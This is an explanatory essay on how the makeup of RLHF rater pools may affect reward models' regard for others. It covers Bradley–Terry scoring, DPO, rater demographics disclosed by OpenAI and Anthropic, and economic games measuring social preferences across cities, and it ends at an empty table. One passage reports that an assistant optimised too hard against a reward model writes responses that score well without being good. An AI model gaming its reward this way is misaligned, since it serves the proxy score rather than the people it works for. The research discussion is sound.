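# How the makeup of the rater pool shapes preference data and the regard for others in reward models

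## Human raters, preference data and reward models

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. To build one, developers of chat assistants pay raters (also called annotators or labellers) to read two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the best one. They fit the reward model to these choices, then train the assistant to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

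Because raters supply the standard, their habits of judgement may end up in the assistant. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the composition of the feedback group as a separate question and argue that raters' social, cultural and political perspectives may significantly influence the model. Their argument comes from the philosophy of science, and they offer no experiment to support it.

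People differ measurably in how much weight they give to other people's welfare and to fairness. If these differences follow country or culture, hiring raters in Dhaka rather than Denver could produce a reward model that weighs other people's interests differently. Whether this happens depends a good deal on which parts of a rater's judgement the training procedure keeps.

### From a choice to a score

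The best-documented case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI started from GPT-3, a base model, which is a language model trained only to continue text. Labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked between four and nine machine-written responses from best to worst. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, and dropped the ties. Each remaining pair became one record of preference data, containing the prompt, the response the labeller preferred and the response the labeller rejected.

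Preference data records little about why a rater preferred a response. OpenAI's labellers ranked responses, graded each from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked raters how strongly they preferred one response to another, discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A rater therefore leaves the same kind of record whether they reject a response because it is cruel to a third party or because it rambles, so a reward model can learn regard for others only from patterns across many pairs.

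The reward model is itself a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number where it used to output probabilities for the next word. To connect those numbers with raters' choices, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise from scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

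Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Conversely, if raters choose A over B 88 times in 100, A's fitted score will be about two points higher than B's. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set the average score of the labellers' own demonstrations to 0.

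For each record, the training algorithm computes the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. A record's effect on the score difference is proportional to one minus the probability, so a choice the model predicts at 88% has a weight of 0.12, while one it predicts at 12% has a weight of 0.88. Each unexpected choice therefore moves the scores more than an expected one, but if unexpected choices are rare, the common ones will still outweigh them.

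The resulting probabilities apply only to the people who did the rating. Bai and colleagues tested them on comparisons held back from training. The probabilities from a model trained on helpfulness data alone closely matched how often raters made each choice, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. Bai and colleagues expect the scores to predict users' preferences only if the crowd workers represent those users well.

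### From the score to an assistant

Once fitted, the reward model stands in for the raters, applying whatever it learned from them to text they never saw. The assistant writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI ran 256,000 such rounds over about 31,000 customer prompts, with no human labels at this stage.

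The researchers subtracted from each score a penalty that grows as the assistant's output drifts away from that of the fine-tuned model it started as. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in, and an assistant optimized too strongly against it will produce responses that score well without being good. Bai and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their data in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained an assistant against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with the model used in training giving the higher scores. The penalty also limits how far raters of any background can pull the assistant away from its starting point, so two reward models may differ by more than the two assistants trained against them.

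Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO and RLHF as two popular approaches. DPO still depends on raters' choices, because it trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the original model as the reference point. Each response has an implicit score, which is the logarithm of the probability the trained model gives it divided by the probability the frozen copy gives it. If training makes one response three times as likely as before (a log ratio of 1.1) and its rival half as likely (−0.7), the first response leads by 1.8. That lead, multiplied by a constant, replaces the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. A DPO model can therefore serve as a reward model, and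 Mire and colleagues tested DPO models alongside separately trained reward models.

### Pool composition and what it leaves out

Pool composition means the share of judgements that each group of raters supplies. A group may be a country or a cultural zone, which is a set of countries whose people give similar answers to the World Values Survey.

The weighting is there because a few raters do most of the work. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowd workers produced about 80% of the data, or about 4% each on average. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports a similar concentration in the company's red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful responses. About 50 of some 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks. A headcount of such a pool may therefore be a misleading guide to whose judgements the reward model learned from.

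Rater pools of 40 and 4,000 people can have the same proportion of each group. Adding raters in the same proportions averages out personal quirks but doesn't change any tilt between groups. In a small pool, though, personal quirks and group differences are hard to tell apart. OpenAI used about 40 contractors and had most comparisons labelled by a single person, so one or two people could represent a whole country, and their personal tastes would look like national ones.

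Preference data also depends on the instructions raters receive. OpenAI's researchers told labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluations. The same people would have produced different preference data under the second set of instructions. The evaluation guidelines also list treating other people with kindness and respect as an example of harmless behaviour, so labellers had to consider regard for others whatever their own inclinations. Anthropic mostly let its crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. If raters' culture affects their judgements, we would expect a larger effect under loose instructions like Anthropic's.

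OpenAI narrowed its pool further by selecting labellers partly for agreement with its own researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on both flagging sensitive text and ranking responses. A contractor from Manila who passes that test judges rather like a researcher in San Francisco, so the pool's mix of nationalities may overstate its diversity of judgement.

Preference data also depends on the choice of prompts. OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train the InstructGPT reward model, and more than 96% of the whole dataset was in English. Labellers tagged 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as involving sensitive content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. Raters with very different attitudes to other people's welfare could agree on which responses were better for most of the other prompts.

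One result in Ouyang and colleagues suggests that it matters little who does the labelling within such a pool. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, only slightly below the 72.4% for labellers whose data they had trained on. But they formed the groups to hold similar amounts of data and do not report dividing them by nationality. All the labellers had also passed the same screening, and very few of the prompts raised a moral question. We therefore don't think the result is much evidence about culture either way.

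### Who the raters were in 2022

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Ten (52.6%) identified as Southeast Asian and six (31.6%) as white. Respondents could evidently choose more than one category.

Later papers have repeated these figures with small changes. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what developers disclose about their training, gives 53% as the share of labellers based in Southeast Asia, although the survey question was about ethnicity. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) states in the present tense that OpenAI's annotators are predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi. The survey's answers on nationality were 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with the rest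 spread thinly across seven other countries. Bangladesh is in South Asia, but the published ethnic categories include no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshi respondents probably make up part of the "Southeast Asian" total. Nationality is the relevant measure for studying national differences, and each of the two largest national groups had only about four people.

For Anthropic's early pool, Bai and colleagues recruited mainly US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and some through Upwork. They also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce, but stopped because spot checks suggested considerably lower quality, though they say they did not study this systematically. They evaluated individual workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. This test presumably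 favours fluent writers of English. A practical decision about writing quality therefore did much to make the pool American, without anyone having to decide whose values the model should have.

| | Ouyang and colleagues: OpenAI labellers | Bai and colleagues: general workers | Bai and colleagues: "select" workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
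| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

The select workers were about 30 people who regularly received the high-priority tasks. Anthropic drew many of them from its most prolific contributors, so the pool, weighted by judgements, was probably somewhat less white than the larger survey suggests. We can't be more exact because all three columns count people rather than judgements, and the surveys were anonymous, so nobody can match respondents to their judgements. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* acknowledges that this problem kept Anthropic's researchers from testing whether workers' backgrounds affected their attacks. For legal reasons, OpenAI could not hire by demographic criteria, so it instead asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

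Google's *LaMDA* (2022), on an early dialogue model, also documents its rater pools with demographic tables. It reports that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented and says that the crowd workers may not reflect the user base.

### What developers have disclosed since

Later papers give only partial information about their raters. The red-teamers and annotators behind *STAR* (2024), a project on red-teaming methods, were 55% white and 24% Black, a more varied group than Anthropic's. All of them lived in the United States, "for logistical reasons", so their variety is little guide to differences between countries. For *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual model, the company Cohere recruited human evaluators by their proficiency in the relevant languages and did not formally collect demographic data. Recruiting by language is a promising way to reach raters in many countries. But these evaluators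 judged the finished model, and without data on where they live, language is only a rough proxy for culture (Spanish and English each cover several cultures).

Developers of the best-known commercial models have published little about their raters. Chalkidis found nothing further on how OpenAI hires or selects labellers in the documentation of any model after InstructGPT, through GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic states in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it works with several data-work platforms, whose workers select preferred outputs among other tasks, so people were still supplying preferences in 2025. Google reports that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data and evaluation projects on Gemini. It does not list country, and it is unclear whether these projects include preference data.

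For recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models, these documents do not give the number of raters, their countries, or how many judgements each group supplied. They also omit the number of human comparisons, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the comparisons comes from AI. The audit dates from September 2025, so it does not cover models released since. Research datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment record raters' countries, which makes them more useful for studying culture than anything the large developers have published.

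The size of the move toward specialist raters, people hired for their knowledge of programming, medicine or law, is just as hard to judge from these documents. The move would favour people with long educations, though the 2022 pools were already highly educated. We don't know whether it concentrates rating in a few rich countries or spreads it more widely.

We know somewhat more about how AI labels began to replace human ones. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI feedback, guided by a written list of principles, for harmlessness. Chalkidis reports that developers increasingly rely on such synthetic data, and that OpenAI added synthetic comparisons to GPT-4's reward-model data to reduce made-up facts. In our view this matters more for regard for others than for most other traits, because differences in that regard would most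 plausibly show in judgements about harm to third parties, which Anthropic handed to AI first. The written principles then replace some of the raters' influence on those judgements. Anthropic's principles draw partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and include instructions to consider non-Western perspectives. Human raters still have some influence, because the assistant that Anthropic set out to make harmless had already learned from human judgements of helpfulness.

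RLHF also takes up a smaller part of training than it once did. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) counts preference training as one of three kinds of optimisation used after pretraining. The newest trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can verify, so it needs no rater to choose between responses. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Regard for others could well be one of those preferences, but his account gives some reason to expect the makeup of the rater pool to have modest effects.

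Users may also supply ratings. Lodoen and Orchard show ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two responses, and presume that the answers will train a future reward model. If so, the rater pool includes the users who choose to answer, and its makeup could shift with every new market the product enters.

The lack of disclosure makes it hard to trace a reward model's behavior to its raters. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on prompts and responses converted by rule from mainstream English into African American Language. The models' agreement with the original preferences fell by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The cause could be raters unfamiliar with the dialect, the base models, or something unnatural in the converted text. As the researchers note, outsiders have limited visibility into who annotated most reward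 datasets, so the data needed to distinguish these explanations is mostly unavailable.

### The four premises

For pool composition to change how much a reward model values other people's welfare, four things have to be true together:

1. **Populations differ.** People in different countries or cultural zones differ in their other-regarding preferences, meaning preferences that depend on what other people receive as well as on what one receives oneself.
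2. **Judgements of texts differ.** The difference shows when these people compare written responses, and not only when they divide money or answer a survey.
3. **Training transmits the difference.** It survives the reduction of each judgement to a bare choice, and the fitting of one set of scores to everyone's choices at once.
4. **The difference survives other influences.** The base model, the instructions, the screening of raters and the AI labels do not drown it out.

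Each premise can be partly true, in which case the difference shrinks at each step. If half of a difference between two populations appeared in their judgements of texts, half of that survived training, and half of the remainder survived the other influences, the reward models would differ by an eighth as much as the people do.

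## Other-regarding preferences and the games that measure them

The evidence that populations differ in their regard for others comes largely from experiments in which people divide real money. Economists say these experiments measure social preferences, another name for other-regarding preferences. Fehr and Charness (2024), in their review *Social Preferences*, define the term to include ill will as well as kindness, so someone who pays to make a rival poorer also has an other-regarding preference.

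Several motives fit this definition. An altruist values any gain to another person, whether that person is richer or poorer. Inequality-averse people value gains to those who have less than they do and resent gains to those who have more. Reciprocal people answer kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility, so the same division of money can please or anger them depending on how it came about. Norm-followers give what they think people ought to give in the situation and feel uncomfortable giving less. Beliefs about what others will do can change behaviour as much as these motives do, although they are not preferences.

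These motives often produce the same act. A person who gives a stranger half their money could be an altruist, an inequality-averse person or a norm-follower. But people with different motives might rate the same response differently. An altruist would dislike a response that helps a poor tenant take petty revenge on a rich landlord, while an inequality-averse person might not mind it.

### Dictators, responders and the Fehr–Schmidt formula

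In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. The players are anonymous and play once, so a purely selfish dictator would give nothing, but real dictators give about 20% on average. In the ultimatum game, the second player, called the responder, can reject the offer, in which case neither player gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer, yet many people reject low ones. Altruism can explain the dictators' gifts but not these rejections, in which responders give up money to leave a stranger with nothing.

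Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), explained both with a dislike of inequality. If x is a player's own payoff and y is the other player's, then the player's satisfaction is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The number α measures how much the player minds each unit they are behind, and β how much they mind each unit they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also keep β between 0 and 1, because someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their advantage.

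Suppose the pie is 10. A dictator who gives away s, up to half, keeps 10 − s and is ahead by 10 − 2s. This gives

U = (10 − s) − β(10 − 2s) = 10 − 10β + (2β − 1)s

Each unit given away changes U by 2β − 1, which is positive only if β exceeds 0.5. With a β of 0.6, keeping everything yields 4 and sharing equally yields 5, so the dictator shares equally. With a β of 0.4, the figures are 6 and 5, so the dictator keeps everything. Unless β is exactly 0.5, the formula predicts one of these two choices and no intermediate split. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data refute this prediction. In one experiment they cite, about 60% of dictators gave away some of the total but less than half of it. They suggest a curved version of the formula, in which a large lead bothers people disproportionately.

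A responder who accepts an offer s below 5 ends up behind by 10 − 2s, so U = s − α(10 − 2s). Rejecting the offer yields 0. Accepting is therefore at least as good as rejecting if

s ≥ 10α / (1 + 2α)

A responder with an α of 0.5 accepts offers of 2.5 or more, and one with an α of 1 accepts 3.33 or more. The threshold rises to 4.44 at an α of 4 but never reaches 5, so no responder rejects an equal split.

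Rejections therefore help estimate α, but a proposer's offer is a poor measure of β. Using a mix of responders chosen to fit earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt calculated that even a purely selfish proposer should offer about a third of the money, because too many responders would reject a smaller offer. Responders receive roughly 40% on average, twice what dictators give, and presumably much of that difference comes from proposers trying to avoid rejection.

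Fehr and Charness also report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, which pooled 297 estimates of the two numbers from 41 articles. (Fehr and Charness write α with the opposite sign. The table uses Fehr and Schmidt's.)

| Experiments | α (being behind) | β (being ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Dictator games only | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Strategic games, where players respond to each other | 0.73 | 0.21 |

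People seem to mind being behind much more when they face someone they can regard as an opponent, which suggests that α and β vary with the type of game and are not fixed traits. In dictator games the average β is larger than the average α, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) found the same reversal when people chose between randomly generated pairs of payoffs. Most participants gave some weight to a stranger's payoff, but they weighted their own about nine times as heavily.

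### Equality or the total

When a dictator divides a fixed sum, each unit given away both helps the other player and narrows the gap between them. Stanley and colleagues point out that this makes altruism and inequality aversion impossible to tell apart. To separate the two motives, researchers need choices in which the total changes.

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), offered people such choices. In one, the participant received 400 either way and decided whether the other person got 400 or 750. Anyone with an α above 0 should choose 400 for the other person, but 69% chose 750. In another, raising the other person's payoff from 400 to 750 cost the participant 25, and half of the participants paid it.

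Charness and Rabin concluded that people care more about raising payoffs, especially low ones, than about closing gaps. For two players, their formula is

U = (1 − λ)x + λ[δ·min(x, y) + (1 − δ)(x + y)]

Here λ is the weight a person puts on everyone's welfare as opposed to their own payoff. δ is the share of that weight that goes to the worse-off player, and the rest goes to the total. Paying 25 to give someone 350 more is worthwhile if λ(1 − δ) is greater than 1/14, so a fairly modest concern for the total is enough (for example, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.5).

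In this formula, another person's gain is never a bad thing, so the formula alone can't explain why responders reject low offers. Charness and Rabin therefore added reciprocity, in which people withdraw their goodwill from those who behave badly and sometimes punish them.

Differences in who took part explain some of the disagreement between the two models. Charness and Rabin's participants were undergraduates. In the studies that Fehr and Charness compare, 7% to 12% of students were inequality-averse, compared with 23% to 68% of people in broad population samples. In a representative Dutch sample, young and educated people minded being behind substantially less than everyone else. This matters for rater pools because most of the OpenAI labellers who answered the company's survey were under 35 and had degrees. A country's average in a representative survey may poorly describe the people there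 who do rating work.

### Intentions, trust and beliefs

Without the added reciprocity, both formulas depend only on who ends up with what. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether final payoffs alone explain rejections, using an ultimatum game in which the proposer had only two options. Responders rejected a split that gave the proposer 8 and them 2 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered 5–5, but 18% of the time when the proposer had no alternative to 8–2. The payoffs were identical, so the difference must come from how responders saw the proposer's intentions. An α calculated from ordinary rejections therefore partly reflects resentment at being treated badly.

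The trust game is meant to measure positive reciprocity, or returning kindness for kindness. In the version used in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015), the first player has £10 and chooses how much to send to the second. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. A selfish second player returns nothing, so money sent back is evidence of some regard for the sender, but the motive is less clear. If the first player sends £5, the second has £15 and the first has £5 left. Returning £5 could express gratitude, but it would also leave both players with £10. The first player's decision is even harder to interpret, since sending money may reflect generosity, a taste for risk or confidence that the other player will pay it back.

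Beliefs matter most in the public goods game. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez gave each of four players £10 and asked how much they would put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among them. Each pound contributed returns 50p to the contributor but earns the group £2. The group therefore earns most if everyone puts in everything, but each player earns most by putting in nothing.

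Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, play this game in separate groups, and both have an α of 1 and a β of 0.6. With more than two players, the Fehr–Schmidt formula averages the gaps between a player and each of the others. Ana expects the other three in her group to contribute everything. If she does the same, everyone earns £20 and her U is 20. If she keeps her £10, she earns £25 and the others £15 each, so her U is only 25 − 0.6 × 10 = 19, and she therefore contributes. Ben expects the others in his group to contribute nothing. If he contributes his £10, he earns £5 and the others £15 each, so his U is 5 − 1 × 10 = −5. He keeps the money instead, because his U is then 10.

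An observer would call Ana generous and Ben selfish, although their preferences are identical. Even if Ana expected just one of the other three to contribute nothing, she would do better by keeping her money, which would give her a U of 16, than by contributing, which would give her about 11.7. Low contributions in a country may therefore mean that people there care little about others, or that they expect little from them. Of these two, only how much people care about others would probably affect a rater's choice between two texts.

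Researchers also run the game with a second stage, in which players see what each of the others contributed and can pay to reduce the others' earnings. In the experiments without punishment that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of players contributed nothing in the final round, whereas in an experiment with punishment by Fehr and Gächter, roughly 80% contributed everything. Even a selfish player has good reason to contribute if they expect punishment, so high contributions in this version are weak evidence of goodwill. Punishing is better evidence of a player's preferences because it costs the punisher money, but the motive could be a dislike of being behind, anger at free riders or a wish to uphold a norm. Some players even punish people who contributed as much as they did or more. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can't account for this antisocial punishment unless β is strongly negative, which would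 mean that the punisher enjoys being ahead.

### The rater as a spectator

In all four games, the people making the decisions are stakeholders because their own money is at stake. A spectator instead divides money between two other people and earns the same amount regardless of the split. Economists have used spectators to compare views of fairness across many countries.

A rater is closer to a spectator, because choosing the response that treats a third party more kindly costs the rater no money. So someone with a β of 0.1, who would keep all the money as a dictator, might well choose the fairer of two texts. This suggests that differences in how much people will give up for others should matter less for preference data than differences in what they consider fair.

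A common way of modelling norm-following leads to the same conclusion. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) describes the satisfaction of a person who does less than the norm requires as x − γ(c − c*)², where c is how cooperatively the person acts, c* is the norm, and γ is how strongly the person wants to follow it. A stakeholder has to weigh the norm against money, but a spectator has no money at stake, so even a small γ is enough for the spectator's choice to mostly reflect the norm.

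The Fehr–Schmidt formula is not much use for spectators, because it covers only the gaps between oneself and others. Consider a spectator who earns 20 and has 6 to divide between two workers. A 3–3 split leaves the workers 17 and 17 behind the spectator, while a 6–0 split leaves them 14 and 20 behind. The average gap is 17 either way, so the formula gives the spectator the same utility from both splits. Charness and Rabin's formula works better. The spectator's own payoff is the same under every option, so it drops out of the comparison and the choice depends on δ. The spectator prefers a 3–3 split to an 8–2 split, which has a larger total, only if δ is above 0.8. Two raters who would both give up very little of their own money could still disagree about that choice.

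Fehr and Charness warn that spectator experiments can't identify selfish people, and so may exaggerate how much ideals of fairness affect behaviour when a person's own money is at stake. This is a serious problem for predicting tax evasion but less so for reward models, because raters, like spectators, have no money at stake in the content of the response.

The analogy has limits, though. A spectator's decision moves real money between real people, while a rater judges words, usually about people who don't exist. A spectator has only the division to think about, but a rater also has to judge accuracy, clarity and tone, and may not notice that one response is less fair to somebody. Raters may also side with the user who wrote the prompt, particularly if they can imagine asking the same question, which would give them some of a stakeholder's partiality.

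Raters do have one stake of their own, which is keeping the work. OpenAI selected labellers partly for agreement with its researchers, which gave candidates a reason to report the view they thought the company held. A closer parallel is the Krupka–Weber task, which Niszczota and Antoniou used with 1,153 people in Britain. Participants rated the social appropriateness of 11 ways to split £10 and could earn a 50p bonus for matching the most common rating. The task is designed to measure what people think others approve of. Preference data may measure the same thing by accident, if raters report what they think the employer's norms are instead of their own.

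Niszczota and Antoniou also found that people judged splits less appropriate when a language model had made them on someone's behalf than when a person had, although the most common answer about which split was best was the same in both cases. Raters usually know they are judging a machine, so they may hold it to somewhat different standards than a human adviser, and no game between people would show this.

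### Whether the games predict behaviour elsewhere

A more general objection is that the games may reveal little beyond how people play games. Levitt and List made the best-known version of this argument in 2007. As Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez summarise it, participants know that experimenters are watching, and their choices are unlikely to stay anonymous. Context affects those choices, and experimenters can't fully control it. The stakes and the participants differ from those in most real situations, and the range of choices and the time horizon are artificially narrow.

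Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested the objection by having the same people play all four games and later face one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone. How people played the games explained little of what they did in those situations, and no more of the good deeds they reported from their past. For the version published in 2019, they also pooled the earlier literature and found that the average correlation between behaviour in a game and behaviour outside it was only 0.14, with 39.7% of the correlations statistically significant.

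Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, tested whether a lack of context explained why dictator games predict giving outside the lab poorly. They paid students in Barcelona for taking part in a study and then had an assistant ask them for a charitable donation as they crossed a campus square. These donations had a correlation of 0.21 with giving in a standard dictator game a few days earlier. The researchers then made the game more like the request in the square by replacing the other student with a charity, then having participants earn the money before giving, and finally having an assistant collect it in person. The correlation rose to 0.65 in the final version, with most of the increase coming when participants had to earn the money. But giving in the final version had almost no correlation (0.03) with whether students followed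 up an email about volunteering, a different kind of helpfulness.

These results also partly support the games, because donating in the square and showing interest in volunteering had a correlation of just 0.02. If one real act of generosity barely predicts another, it is unreasonable to expect a game to predict both. Some laboratory measures have predicted behaviour in the field. Fehr and Charness describe a field study in which workers put in more effort after a pay rise if they saw it as making their pay fairer and had shown reciprocal preferences in a laboratory experiment.

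Random errors in individual choices largely cancel out in a national average, so low correlations matter less for comparisons between countries if random error causes them. Wang and Navarro-Martinez's results suggest that it isn't the main cause, because a single decision about less than €5 predicted donations well once the situations were alike. The standard game probably involves different motives from donating, and averaging over more people won't fix that. However, their final version was nearly the same as the request in the square, so some of the 0.65 may reflect people repeating the same choice.

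The games are therefore reasonable evidence that people in different places treat strangers differently under the same rules, but weaker evidence about how the same people would rate a chatbot's answers. Economists who use the games do not seem to have had rating in mind. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers in leading economics journals and sorted the real situations linked to the games in those papers into 22 categories, including charity, tipping and military action. A wider review and a survey of experimental economists pointed to a similar set, so researchers largely agree on what the games should relate to. Rating texts was not among the categories, and the nearest one, academic writing and publishing, came up in a single paper.

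## How cooperation and punishment differ between societies

The largest body of evidence on how people in different societies treat strangers comes from the public goods game. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same version of the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston to Chengdu. Their results, which people often cite as proof that cooperation depends on culture, support that claim, but how strongly depends a great deal on whether the players could punish one another.

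### One game in sixteen cities

The students played in anonymous groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. If all four contributed everything, each finished the round with 32 tokens. If one free rider contributed nothing and the other three contributed everything, the free rider finished with 44 and the others with 24.

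A second condition, which most students played after the first, added a punishment stage to each round. Students could assign up to ten deduction points to each of the others, and each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. Four points were therefore enough to cancel the 12 tokens that a lone free rider gained by not contributing. Students did not learn who had punished them.

The table shows the average contribution per round, out of 20. The cultural zones are those used in *Culture and Cooperation* (Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, 2010), a reanalysis of the data.

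| City | Cultural zone | Students | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | English-speaking | 56 | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | Protestant Europe | 68 | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| St. Gallen | Protestant Europe | 96 | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Zurich | Protestant Europe | 92 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Nottingham | English-speaking | 56 | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | Confucian | 84 | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Bonn | Protestant Europe | 60 | 9.2 | 14.5 |
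| Melbourne | English-speaking | 40 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | Confucian | 96 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Minsk | Orthodox/ex-communist | 68 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | Orthodox/ex-communist | 152 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | Orthodox/ex-communist | 44 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | Arabic-speaking | 52 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | Southern Europe | 64 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | Arabic-speaking | 48 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
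| Athens | Southern Europe | 44 | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, students in Western cities did not consistently contribute more or less than students elsewhere. Students in Minsk, Muscat and Dnipropetrovsk contributed more than students in Boston, and those in Melbourne contributed the least. Contributions fell from round to round in almost every city.

Punishment nearly doubled the gap in contributions between the highest and lowest city, from 6.6 tokens to 12.3. Contributions rose in 11 of the 16 pools, though some of these increases were only weakly significant, and didn't change significantly in the other five. Punishment also reversed some of the rankings. Weighted by the number of students, the three English-speaking pools contributed less than the three ex-communist pools without punishment (7.3 tokens versus 10.1) but more with it (15.9 versus 11.9). Someone using these data to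 guess which raters care more about others would therefore reach opposite conclusions with and without punishment.

### Antisocial punishment

Students in all 16 cities punished free riders, and the differences between cities in how harshly they did so were only weakly significant. In Boston, for example, students spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing someone who had contributed up to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens punishing someone who had contributed at least 11 less.

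The cities differed much more in how harshly students punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. This antisocial punishment was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, students punished generous contributors as harshly as free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

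One likely reason is that people who expect punishment whatever they do have little to gain by contributing more. Consistent with this, low contributors responded less to punishment in cities where antisocial punishment was common. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the cities whose students later spent most on antisocial punishment already had lower contributions in the first round of the punishment game, before anyone had been punished. Those students may have expected less of the others from the start, or may have anticipated the punishment.

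Herrmann and colleagues favour revenge as the motive for antisocial punishment. Students punished this way more after being punished in the previous round. The effect was highly significant in seven pools and weakly significant in two more. Since students didn't know who had punished them, they would naturally have suspected the high contributors. The researchers also consider other motives, including a wish to finish ahead, resentment of people who make one look stingy, and suspicion of strangers in societies where people cooperate mostly within close networks.

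They then compared punishment with two measures of each country. The first, norms of civic cooperation, comes from World Values Survey questions about whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging can ever be justified. The second is an index of the rule of law, which covers the courts, the police and the enforcement of contracts. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with weaker civic norms and in those with a weaker rule of law, and each relationship held when the researchers controlled for the other measure. Free riders were also punished more harshly where civic norms were stronger, but their punishment was not significantly related to the rule of law.

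These correlations are probably less certain than their significance levels suggest. The statistical tests treat each group of four students as an independent observation, but two groups in Athens don't provide two independent measurements of Greek courts. A comparison between countries has only 15 data points, and the countries differ in many other ways. Antisocial punishment also had highly significant correlations with several other social indicators, so the data don't establish civic norms or the law as the cause.

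### What the order of play did in Istanbul

The city averages also depend on the order of the games. Most students played ten rounds without punishment first, and many of them had seen cooperation collapse before they started the game with punishment.

Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi (2023), in *The Seeds of Success*, tested how much this mattered. They recruited 120 students from the same subject pool at the same university in Istanbul. Half played only the game without punishment, and the other half played only the game with punishment.

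| | Without punishment | With punishment | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
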